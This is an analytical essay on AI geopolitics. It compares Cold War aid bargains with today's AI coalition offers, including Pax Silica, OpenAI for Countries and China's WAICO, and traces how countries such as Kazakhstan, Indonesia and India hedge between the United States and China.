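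The American National Exhibition in Moscow in 1959 showed Soviet visitors a modern kitchen but offered no technology in return for alignment, so it was an attempt at persuasion rather than a bargain. Its effect was less simple than Nixon hoped. *Who Will Beat Whom?* (2008), the historian Susan Reid's study of visitors' comments, found admiration mixed with disappointment, patriotism and scorn for gadgets. Khrushchev's reaction may have mattered more. He accepted consumer plenty as the measure of success, and in 1961 his party promised to overtake American output per head by 1970. His successors were still judged by that comparison, and the Soviet Union kept falling short.

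### Seeds and grain for India

Amodei hopes for an AI-driven "second Green Revolution", but he does not mention that the first was meant to prevent communist revolution. William Gaud, who ran the American aid agency USAID, used the term "Green Revolution" in March 1968 to contrast bigger harvests with a "Red Revolution" like the Soviet one. The new seeds included wheat that Norman Borlaug had bred in Mexico, with short stems that could hold up the heavy ears produced by fertiliser. India bought 18,000 tons of this seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

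India relied on American grain, which it bought cheaply in rupees. When drought struck in 1965 and 1966, President Lyndon Johnson approved shipments only a month or so at a time, a practice his officials called the "short tether". He wanted India to spend more on agriculture and to stop criticising the war in Vietnam. India did spend more on agriculture, partly because its agriculture minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, also wanted this, but it continued to criticise the war. In July 1966 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi joined Soviet leaders in Moscow in calling for an end to the American bombing.

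Nick Cullather's *The Hungry World* (2010) argues that Johnson's officials also exaggerated the famine to win support for his policy. Indian leaders concluded that they should never again depend on foreign grain, and American seeds helped them end that dependence. In 1971 India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, mainly because of its conflict with Pakistan.

Washington could withhold grain shipments, but it had less control over seed, because farmers could save some of each wheat harvest and sow it again. Seed could also spread to the other side of the Cold War. South Vietnamese farmers called one American-backed rice variety "Honda rice" because a good crop could pay for a motorcycle, and Communist North Vietnam was soon growing it too.

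### The Aswan Dam and the non-aligned

In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered Egypt $70 million towards a high dam on the Nile at Aswan, alongside a $200 million World Bank loan. President Gamal Abdel Nasser disliked the conditions, which would have given the Bank influence over Egypt's budget and borrowing. The US government objected to his arms purchases from the Soviet bloc and his recognition of communist China, and senators from cotton-growing states did not want to help a rival cotton producer. On 19 July 1956 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, withdrew the offer.

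A week later Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal, saying its tolls would pay for the dam. Britain, France and Israel invaded, and the United States pressed them to withdraw. In 1958 the Soviet Union agreed to finance the first stage, and its engineers helped complete the dam in 1970.

Soviet aid did not secure Egypt's lasting alignment. Nasser kept Egyptian communists in prison while Soviet engineers worked on the Aswan High Dam. His successor, Anwar Sadat, expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers in 1972, and by the end of the decade Egypt had aligned with the United States. That partnership has lasted longer than the one with Moscow and has brought Egypt large amounts of aid every year.

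When Dulles withdrew the offer, Nasser was on his way home from Yugoslavia with India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, after talks with Tito. Those three, with Sukarno of Indonesia and Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, led the founding of the Non-Aligned Movement at Belgrade in 1961. Members were supposed to stay out of the great powers' military alliances, but they could take aid from either side or both. Dulles had called neutrality immoral except in very exceptional circumstances. Robert Rakove shows in *Kennedy, Johnson, and the Nonaligned World* (2012) that President Kennedy had some success courting these governments without asking them to choose sides, before relations soured under Johnson.

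### When an offer bought alignment

Conditions worked best when they strengthened people in the recipient country who already wanted the same thing, such as western Europe's free-market politicians or Subramaniam. David Engerman's *The Price of Aid* (2018) describes Indian officials using both superpowers' money in their own disputes over economic policy. A donor can help one side win such a dispute but can't easily start one. This is a problem for Amodei's terms of June 2026, under which a member state must renounce AI-powered repression. A shaky democracy may contain many people who would welcome outside backing for that rule, but in an autocracy such people are unlikely to be in the government.

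Recipients could stay non-aligned when they had another supplier. India could resist safeguards because several countries wanted to sell it nuclear technology, and Nasser could turn from the United States to the Soviet Union. Export controls on chips therefore have a second use for the entente strategy, because limiting the computing power China can offer abroad makes the coalition's offer harder to refuse. Chinese open-weight models weaken this effect by giving other countries an alternative.

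Conditions on aid backfired when a donor demanded a change in foreign policy and then rationed or withdrew something a leader had publicly counted on. Giving in would have made Nasser or Indira Gandhi look like a client of the donor. Where alignment lasted, it usually also depended on a security guarantee and continuing benefits. NATO and open trade continued to benefit western Europe long after Marshall Plan aid ended.

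### Did abundance bring down the Soviet Union?

The phrase "eternal 1991" implies that the democracies won in 1991 through strength and prosperity, and that AI could make such a victory permanent. Historians give Western abundance a smaller, less direct role. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), Stephen Kotkin argues that the capitalist boom after 1945 destroyed socialism's claim to offer a better life. But he thinks the Soviet Union could have limped on for years, and fell because leaders who still believed in socialism tried to reform it.

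Other accounts give more weight to money or national politics. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms in the 1990s, argued in *Collapse of an Empire* (2007) that the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s left Moscow unable to pay for imported grain without Western loans. Vladislav Zubok's *Collapse* (2021) blames Mikhail Gorbachev's mishandled economic and political reforms. Serhii Plokhy's *The Last Empire* (2014) stresses the role of the republics, above all Ukraine, which voted for independence in December 1991. President George H. W. Bush had warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism" four months earlier because he wanted the Soviet Union to hold together.

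The best evidence that abundance won people over is what the elite and the people of eastern Europe wanted once they were free to choose. Boris Yeltsin, later Russia's president, visited a Texas supermarket in 1989 and wrote that it had made him despair for the Soviet people. In March 1990 most East German voters chose parties promising rapid union with West Germany and its currency. But West Germany had been richer for decades, and its wealth became decisive only after Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the East German government.

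A rich rival can weaken a ruling party's confidence for a long time without removing it. The Soviet Union collapsed 44 years after Marshall's speech, while Amodei expects the critical period for AI to last only a few years. China's leaders have also studied the Soviet collapse closely, and Xi Jinping has complained that nobody in the Soviet party was man enough to resist its dissolution. They will judge any offer from the coalition with that history in mind.

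### Where AI is different

O'Keefe (2024) proposes a similar bargain for AI in *Chips for Peace*, but warns that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Those uses can make the offer more attractive. Eisenhower's officials expected that nuclear power would not be competitive for a decade or more, and worried about overselling it, while an AI model can be useful to a clinic or a tax office within weeks. But inspectors, who can weigh uranium, have no comparable way to check what a government does with a model, and the same system that runs a tax office may also be used to search for dissidents.

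Ownership has changed too. In the 1950s the American government owned the enriched uranium it shared, and could lend, lease or donate it. Private companies own today's best AI models. Governments can stop these companies from exporting, but someone has to pay them to supply poor countries at a loss, and O'Keefe notes that arms-control bodies have struggled for money. He also thinks his plan depends on private firms doing most of the development and on governments regulating them in good faith, which becomes less likely as armies start to want the same systems.

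The largest difference is that software can be copied freely. A reactor needs fresh fuel, so its supplier keeps some influence for as long as it runs, though Iran found other sources. Model weights, like wheat seed, need no resupply, and O'Keefe fears that a country could leave the agreement and keep the weights and chips it had received. Access to a model over the internet is like Johnson's grain, except that the supplier can cut it off in seconds rather than weeks. A government that remembers Johnson's short tether has good reason to ask for weights, and chips on its own territory, rather than access, but the coalition would find weights and chips the hardest to take back.

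## What is offered to other countries today, and on what terms

Amodei's 2024 essay describes the offer in step 4 of the entente strategy in only a few lines. Other writers have since worked out how such an exchange could operate, and the American government and OpenAI have begun to make real offers. The proposed exchanges would give other countries more than the current programmes do, and would also require more in return.

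### Two designs

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe, a legal researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposes an agreement with three linked commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes. Those that benefit most from AI would share the gains with the others. All members would cooperate to keep dangerous systems away from countries outside the agreement. Each commitment makes the others easier to accept, because sharing compensates members for what they lose by regulating, and export limits stop outsiders from getting ahead by ignoring the safety rules.

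The rules would cover only models capable enough to threaten global security, and members could regulate everything else as they liked. Governments would monitor the largest cloud-computing companies to find out who was training such models. An international body would write the standards and send experts to check compliance, and members would also assess each other, as countries already do for nuclear safety and money laundering. Members could expel a country that broke the rules, which would cut it off from frontier chips and models.

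O'Keefe suggests several benefits that poorer members could choose from: subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training, or cash. He wants these countries to help write the terms from the start. Some governments in the Global South feel that the IAEA's benefits never matched its promises, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He expects democracies to be the core members because they control the chip industry, but he leaves open whether to admit only democracies. He would have members make safety commitments to one another, whereas Amodei's 2024 proposal asked them to support a strategy to promote democracy.

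*The Compute Coalition* by Phillips-Robins and colleagues proposes a loose network explicitly for democracies, with no formal organisation. Members would not have to agree on every part of AI policy. They would contribute what the United States lacks, such as Canadian hydroelectric power, Australian sunshine and European capital. In return they would get data centres on their own soil, which a government can tax, inspect and regulate far more easily than a service supplied from another continent. Members would need to approve projects faster and might have to meet common security standards.

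The strongest incentive is preferential access to chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues base their proposal on the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers, but they would prefer a version that Washington negotiates with its allies instead of imposing on them. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

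This is a bargain among countries that already have something to trade. A poor country without spare electricity, capital or a place in the chip supply chain would get little from it, unless richer members chose to be generous.

The Carnegie paper also helps explain why Washington might prefer other partners. Its financial model compares what a 100-megawatt data centre would earn in ten countries, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) comes first. Officials there can tell state-owned utilities to connect a data centre ahead of other customers, and a typical project takes about 22 months. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn against relying too much on the Gulf monarchies, which in their view have uncomfortably close ties to China's government and want to use AI for surveillance and social control. The region is also dangerous. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026,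 and in the model the country would drop from first place to sixth in a long war.

### Complete AI systems for allies

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised to export hardware, models, software, applications and standards "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. It would also use incentives and pressure to get key allies to adopt matching export controls, so that they do not supply adversaries with technology the United States wants to withhold. Membership therefore depends on how a government deals with America's adversaries, not on how it treats its own citizens.

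An executive order that Trump signed the same week left the selling to companies. Groups of American firms would propose complete packages for particular countries or regions, and the government would support the ones it chose, for instance with loans and guarantees. The customer would pay a commercial price, perhaps on easier credit. Nearly a year later, Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how the administration's coalition would work in practice, and that they saw few signs of tools for building it beyond the export programme.

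OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, is a similar offer from a single company. OpenAI said it would help governments build data centres at home, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs, and set up national funds for new AI companies. Partner countries would share the cost and also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's wider data-centre project. Stargate's largest sites are in the United States, so partner countries would be helping to fund the American lead in AI.

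OpenAI's definition of "democratic AI" would in principle admit a monarchy, and the company's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. The UAE agreed that month to host a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and its partners aimed to open the first fifth in 2026. Iran's armed forces have since publicly threatened the site. OpenAI announced further sites in Norway and Britain later in 2025.

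### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

Pax Silica is the closest thing to an actual coalition. The State Department runs it, and its chief architect is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and there were 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* notes that the declaration is a statement of intent and is not legally binding.

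Members of Pax Silica mostly hope it will bring them business. When Norway joined, its trade minister said that the initiative "may" give Norwegian companies better access to advanced technology, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Paraguay joined in October, offering cheap hydroelectric power and minerals. President Santiago Peña said his country would stop merely consuming technology and start producing it. Shortly before Paraguay joined, the American company Crusoe had signed an agreement to build its first Latin American data centre there with a local partner, according to ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica* (2026).

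In return, members are expected to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from unwanted access or control, and to cooperate in enforcing their rules for doing so. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some Indian commentators saw the initiative as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The State Department has always described it as more about AI than about chips.

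Pax Silica has produced far more announcements than results. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that works from official documents, could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). In June Helberg announced a "Pax Pass" to speed members' shipments of AI goods through Panama. In August the department offered up to $50 million for an AI system to check cargo there, and closed applications eight days later. The public listing put the programme's total funding at $0. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not verify that anyone had won the money,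 though it cautions that its search could have missed an award.

The most concrete project is an industrial hub for advanced electronics at New Clark City, north of Manila. It would cover about 1,620 hectares and be the first site any member has developed under Pax Silica, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). The Philippines signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in April, but by 12 November it had not signed the framework agreement for the hub. Its Board of Investments expected it to sign before the end of the year.

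The two governments have already disagreed about whose law would apply. Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency in charge of the site, said in May that the Americans had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for their staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he only wanted legal certainty for investors.

On 15 November, nearly a year after the launch, ten members, including the United States, signed a further document, the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, but were still deciding how to organise the work and promised to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security.

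The AI Opportunity Statement, which thirty-five countries signed in June 2026, is looser still. It covers wider access to AI, faster development and better digital infrastructure, but its firmest commitment is about regulation. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), signatories commit to policies that promote growth over strict rules on AI. Helberg said governments should look at AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not mainly as something to restrict.

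The American offer almost reverses O'Keefe's bargain. He would give poorer countries benefits partly to compensate them for regulating AI strictly, while Washington asks its partners to regulate lightly and promises them nothing definite in return. The American terms are easier to accept because they require very little of a government. But they would do nothing to reduce the danger of a race, and Washington would regard a country's strong safety rules as an obstacle.

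| | What a country gets | What it pays | Conditions | Who takes part | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan exports | Complete American AI systems | Commercial prices, perhaps with American loans | Match American export controls | Any country willing to join the alliance | Companies to propose packages; wider coalition still vague in June 2026 |
| OpenAI for Countries | Data centres, adapted ChatGPT, funds for start-ups | Part of the cost, plus investment in Stargate | Use of AI that fits OpenAI's idea of "democratic AI" | The UAE first, then others including Norway and Britain | Sites announced in 2025 |
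| Pax Silica | Closer ties to AI supply chains, possible investment | No fee; minerals, energy or capital | Protect sensitive technology; not legally binding | 25 countries and the European Union | $250 million announced; Philippine hub agreement unsigned on 12 November |
| AI Opportunity Statement | Cooperation on access and infrastructure | Nothing | Favour growth over strict AI regulation | 35 countries | A shared declaration |

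### How the offers compare with the prize

Amodei's 2024 essay envisages growth of 20% a year in the developing world. Ten years of that would add more than $10,000 a head to incomes in sub-Saharan Africa. For the roughly 1.3 billion people who live there now, that is more than $13 trillion of extra output a year, over two-fifths of US output. The whole Marshall Plan cost less than $200 billion at today's prices, and a programme of the same size relative to US output would now cost about $1.5 trillion.

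The Pax Silica Fund would provide about 19 cents per person if all of it went to sub-Saharan Africa. The money will probably go elsewhere, because no African country has joined. The poorest members are India and the Philippines, and most of the others are rich or middle-income countries that already trade heavily with the United States.

This comparison is a little unfair to Washington. AI that could produce 20% growth does not exist yet, and Amodei expected most of the gains to come from the technology itself, not aid budgets. But governments have to choose a side now, and nobody has promised them a share of those later gains. In the San Francisco Declaration, members recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but do not commit to providing it. The coalition would be asking for support today in return for benefits it could withhold once it no longer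 needed that support. China faces the same difficulty in step 5, but a small country has even less power to make the coalition deliver.

O'Keefe argued in 2024 that benefit-sharing would have to be generous enough to attract countries that could turn to China instead. At present the American offer is attractive mainly to governments that have something American companies want, such as electricity, minerals, money or land for factories.

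### A coalition of democracies?

Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, scores countries each year on political rights and civil liberties and rates them free, partly free or not free. The table uses the ratings in its 2025 edition, which covers events in 2024. ITIF counted 25 signatories in August, including the European Union. Paraguay has joined since, so there are now 25 countries, not counting the EU.

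| Rating | Number | Pax Silica signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 17 | Argentina, Australia, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Israel, Italy, Japan, Norway, Panama, Portugal, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| Partly free | 5 | El Salvador, India, Paraguay, Philippines, Singapore |
| Not free | 3 | Kazakhstan, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |

About two-thirds of the countries are free by this measure. Counting the other members of the European Union separately would raise the share, since Freedom House rated all of them free except Hungary. The share of people who live in free countries is much lower, because India, which is not rated free, has more than half of the 25 countries' population. El Salvador's legislature has abolished presidential term limits since these ratings appeared, so its rating may now be too high.

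The three autocracies matter more than their number suggests, because Washington admitted the Gulf monarchies before most of the world's democracies. Qatar was the eighth country to sign, in January 2026, and the UAE followed two days later, ahead of India, Germany and the European Union. Amodei's plan of June 2026 would admit democracies first and other countries once they met its standards, whereas Washington did not hold the Gulf monarchies to any comparable standard.

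Both Gulf states also belong to the smaller group that signed the San Francisco Declaration, as Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) shows. Freedom House rated six of those ten countries free, two partly free and two not free. Autocracies therefore make up a fifth of this more committed group, compared with about an eighth of all the countries in Pax Silica. Neither the European Union nor any of its members signed.

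Some important democracies have taken part in Pax Silica without signing its founding declaration. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, took part in the first summit but has not signed. The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, has not signed either, although The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* lists it as a member. Some Dutch officials and companies worry that closer alignment would bring more limits on ASML's sales to China.

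Pax Silica can still succeed on its own terms, because its purpose is to secure supply chains and reduce dependence on China, and Qatari capital serves that purpose as well as Norwegian capital does. Eisenhower's nuclear agreements also included dictatorships, as does the outer circle that Aschenbrenner proposes. Amodei's coalition, by contrast, is supposed to spread democracy. In 2024 he wanted countries to earn the benefits by supporting that strategy, and in 2026 by giving up AI-powered repression. The preamble of the San Francisco Declaration refers to "the sovereignty, security, and prosperity of our peoples" but does not mention democracy, and a ruler who wants AI for surveillance can sign the declaration without changing anything at home.

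Leaving out the Gulf states would also have a downside, because they can build data centres quickly and have money to invest, and China would gladly work with them if Washington did not. If Washington applied Amodei's condition to them, the coalition might lose them. Washington has chosen not to apply it, which helps the coalition grow but makes that growth less likely to favour democracy.

### Whether customers can rely on the offer

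A government that builds its hospitals or tax offices around American AI needs to know that the service will continue. In June 2026, a US order to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone for about 18 days. The Commerce Department's order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad, The National reported.

Anthropic said the department had cited a risk that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. The worry had some basis, because models of this kind are good at finding security holes. But the order gave companies in Tokyo or London no more right to the models than companies in Beijing, although Japan and Britain were founding members of Pax Silica.

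Trump had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to remove protections from it. Whatever part this quarrel played in the order, foreign customers now have to consider that their supply of an American model may depend on the supplier's relations with the president as well as on their own conduct.

Helberg launched the AI Opportunity Statement on 25 June, the same month as the order. He did not answer The National's questions about Anthropic, but said the government was managing the release of the most advanced models carefully so that partners around the world did not suffer attacks. A State Department representative said that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica rests on that understanding. The policy is coherent for Washington, but for partners it means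 that the United States alone decides when protection comes first.

In a paper published that month, Phillips-Robins and colleagues had already called allied governments' worries about American reliability understandable, but argued that American technology was indispensable to those governments. Both points can be true, and if they are, a careful government would want to limit its dependence. It could keep a second supplier, insist on running models in its own territory, or use open-weight models for its most important services.

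Running models domestically gives a country only partial protection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a data centre in the country may still belong to a foreign company and contain foreign chips, and that its models will fall behind without regular updates from the developer. They also think that a country hosting even a few per cent of the world's AI computing power could do real harm by threatening to take it offline. A large host such as the UAE might gain this influence, but a country that rents a few hundred chips would not.

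Access to chips has changed as abruptly as access to models. The Biden administration's tiers let close allies such as Germany and Japan buy advanced chips almost freely, but limited sales to India, Israel, Singapore and the UAE. The Trump administration dropped the tiers four months after they were announced. The American rule of 19 November 2026 began requiring licences for chip sales to non-American companies in Singapore, which had signed the San Francisco Declaration four days earlier.

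The coalition could make its offer more dependable by accepting limits on itself. O'Keefe suggested that members should one day adopt formal procedures for export controls that check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". Washington could, for example, promise to consult members before cutting them off, or to keep supplying models that a public service already uses. Neither promise would be easy for a government that fears a dangerous model may leak, and it would want to break them in a short emergency like the one in June.

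Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which several countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026 at China's initiative.

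## How the Global South and non-aligned states have responded

Many governments outside the main alliances are hedging, which means working with two rival powers to avoid depending on either. This is a problem for the entente strategy, because steps 4 and 5 assume that countries that accept the coalition's benefits will also turn away from its rivals. The reaction in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, taken as a political group) suggests that countries can accept the benefits and keep working with the rivals.

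### What WAICO promises

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation of governments that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and steers AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a body of communications authorities in former Soviet states.

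These are aims, and the ministry's account mentions no money, chips or models for members. Xi Jinping made a more definite promise the next day, offering developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of the 130 or so developing countries.

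Nine more countries had signed the WAICO agreement by mid-August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight of them: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. There were still 38 signatories on 10 November, when EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first member to approve the agreement domestically. WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational. Russia has since accepted the agreement too, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

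The table compares WAICO with Pax Silica. A full list of WAICO's 29 founders appears in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from the car and gadget site Supercar Blondie. The site is not a specialist source, but its list includes every founder that the Chinese ministry and China Economic Review name. The founders and the eight later signatories account for 37 of the 38 members. The ratings are from Freedom House's 2025 edition.

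| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | December 2025, by 7 countries | July 2026, by 29 countries |
| Latest count | 25 countries and the European Union | 38 countries |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | International agreement that members approve at home |
| G7 members | 5 | None |
| African members | None | At least 13 |
| Southeast Asian members | 2 | At least 7 |
| Latin American and Caribbean members | 6 | At least 5 |
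| Rated free | 17 of 25 | 4 of the 37 known members |

Most WAICO members are not democracies, but Brazil, Senegal and South Africa are, and none of the three belongs to Pax Silica. *Waico*, an opinion article in Singapore's Business Times, warns Western governments against dismissing the organisation as a show, arguing that it could shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. That is possible, since governments often copy technical standards and training courses voluntarily, but WAICO has not yet produced any.

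### The American letter

By mid-August the US State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to pick a side, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. An American official told Reuters, which saw the draft, that "you can't have it both ways". In the draft, which did not name China, officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and that a country could not combine it with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's.

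It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter, but it has since taken the same position openly. In a statement quoted in The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, it said Washington could not trust a Pax Silica partner that was also seriously involved in a rival project.

The warning had no visible effect on Kazakhstan, the only country then known to be in both groups. It was still in both in late October, and Washington had announced no penalty. WAICO stopped growing after the news of the letter, perhaps because the warning discouraged other countries. But all eight known later members signed on 30 or 31 July, so growth may have stopped because there was a deadline for becoming a founder.

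The American position is also hard to enforce because it adds a condition, staying out of other organisations, that the signatories did not clearly accept. Pax Silica's declaration is not legally binding, and signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement endorsed only a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. Oil makes up about half of the country's exports, and the government hopes AI will improve the rest of the economy and become an export industry itself. Assel Bitabar explains in *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, that the country needs foreign technology to do this.

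Kazakhstan's most important AI technology comes from the United States. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first opened late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. The two main Kazakh-language models are adapted from Meta's open-weight models. In June the AI ministry and the state-controlled telecoms company signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site at the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The plan is for 100,000 advanced processors and $10 billion of investment, and the minister hopes to open the first 186 megawatts in 2027.

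China supplies parts of several layers of the technology, though RUSI finds the full extent harder to establish. Local officials say Chinese companies also invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025, but that figure covers the whole economy, not only AI. Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO gives Kazakhstan's government a part in writing international rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at the opening of the Shanghai conference and spoke second, ahead of the UN secretary-general.

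Tokayev has been careful to praise both sides. In Shanghai he said that WAICO could become a leading institution shaping the future of global AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In October he praised the voluntary safety accord that American technology companies had signed at the White House in September. He suggested that this "Washington Model" could become the core of a UN treaty, according to Helsinki Times' *President Tokayev* (2026). He repeated the idea at an Asian security summit in Baku, according to Qazinform's *President Tokayev suggests CICA states jointly shape Asia's digital future*. Tokayev was complimenting Trump, but Trump's administration does not want a UN treaty. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, had said in February that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

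Kazakhstan has therefore had American chips and Chinese diplomatic attention at the same time. In return, the United States gets a possible source of critical minerals, and China gets a respected president's endorsement of its new organisation. "We don't want this binary choice," said Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, who called her country's position "very precarious". Kazakhstan has long borders with both Russia and China, so it would be risky to offend either of them for the sake of an American data centre.

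### Indonesia

Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, signed the WAICO agreement in July. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of the National Economic Council, later explained the policy at an event held by the University of Hong Kong's business school. "We should be able to be part of both, put it that way," she said. "And choose the best system." Indonesia has followed a similar policy since Sukarno helped found the Non-Aligned Movement.

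Indonesia can bargain because it has the world's largest nickel reserves and a great deal of copper. Chinese companies built most of its nickel smelters and control about three-quarters of its refining capacity, according to a 2025 estimate by C4ADS, an American research group. The United States wants the same minerals. In a trade deal of July 2025, Washington cut a threatened tariff on Indonesian goods from 32% to 19%, and Indonesia agreed to lift restrictions on exports of critical minerals to America. American companies also invest in Indonesian computing, including $1.7 billion that Microsoft promised in 2024 for cloud computing and AI.

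The United States obtained this access to minerals without Indonesia joining Pax Silica, and Indonesia obtained American investment while preparing to join WAICO. Indonesia therefore had little reason to choose between the two groups. The American chip rule of November 2026 gives it even less reason, because the rule treats Indonesia, a WAICO member, no worse than Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica.

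### India

India has moved closest to the United States, though it has not accepted American leadership on how to govern AI. In February 2026 it hosted the first global AI summit in the Global South, after earlier ones in Britain, South Korea and France. The organisers named one of the seven working groups "Democratizing AI Resources", using the word to mean giving more countries access to computing power, data and models, rather than to refer to a system of government as American developers do in their arguments. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration.

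India also joined Pax Silica during the summit. Washington had left India out of the founding group in December, and opposition politicians had criticised the Indian government for that. Relations were also improving because the two countries had just agreed to reduce the heavy tariffs Trump had imposed on Indian goods. In November India signed the San Francisco Declaration, and it has stayed out of WAICO.

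In late 2025 Google had already promised India $15 billion over five years for an AI centre in the south of the country, and Microsoft had promised $17.5 billion over four. India also buys American processors for a government programme that rents computing power cheaply to local researchers and start-ups, partly to reduce its need for American models. One of these start-ups, Sarvam, presented its own models at the summit.

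India gets much less from China and wants less, because Chinese and Indian soldiers fought a deadly battle on their disputed border in 2020. India then banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps and restricted Chinese investment. Even so, in January 2025 its technology minister said that India would run DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own servers, which would keep the data in the country. India also continues to buy Russian weapons, and in 2026 it chairs the BRICS group, which includes China and Russia. It is partly aligned with Washington on AI, more because of the border dispute than because of any American offer.

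### Ethiopia and the African Union

Ethiopia was a founding member of WAICO. Its technology ministry said membership reflected a growing commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and the ministry was explaining its own decision, so neither had much reason to mention doubts. The ministry gave only very general reasons and did not announce any new Chinese project.

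Older Chinese projects may explain more. Chinese companies built most of Ethiopia's telephone network with Chinese loans. In 2021 an American development agency tried to offer an alternative, agreeing to lend up to $500 million to an international group entering the Ethiopian market on condition that none of the money was spent on equipment from Huawei or ZTE. This was a small version of the bargain in step 4, but it didn't lead to wider alignment. In January 2022 the United States also ended Ethiopia's duty-free access to the American market because of abuses during the civil war in Tigray. Whatever its merits, that decision made American benefits look easy to lose.

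The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. It wants African governments to develop their own data, skills and computing power, and to seek foreign investment without committing to one bloc. No African country has joined Pax Silica, so African governments have so far had few offers from its members to reject.

### Singapore and Saudi Arabia

Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and receives American investment, and Anthropic is opening an office there. In late October the government was still considering joining WAICO, according to The Korea Times, and Singapore is not among the 37 known members. In November 2025 its national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

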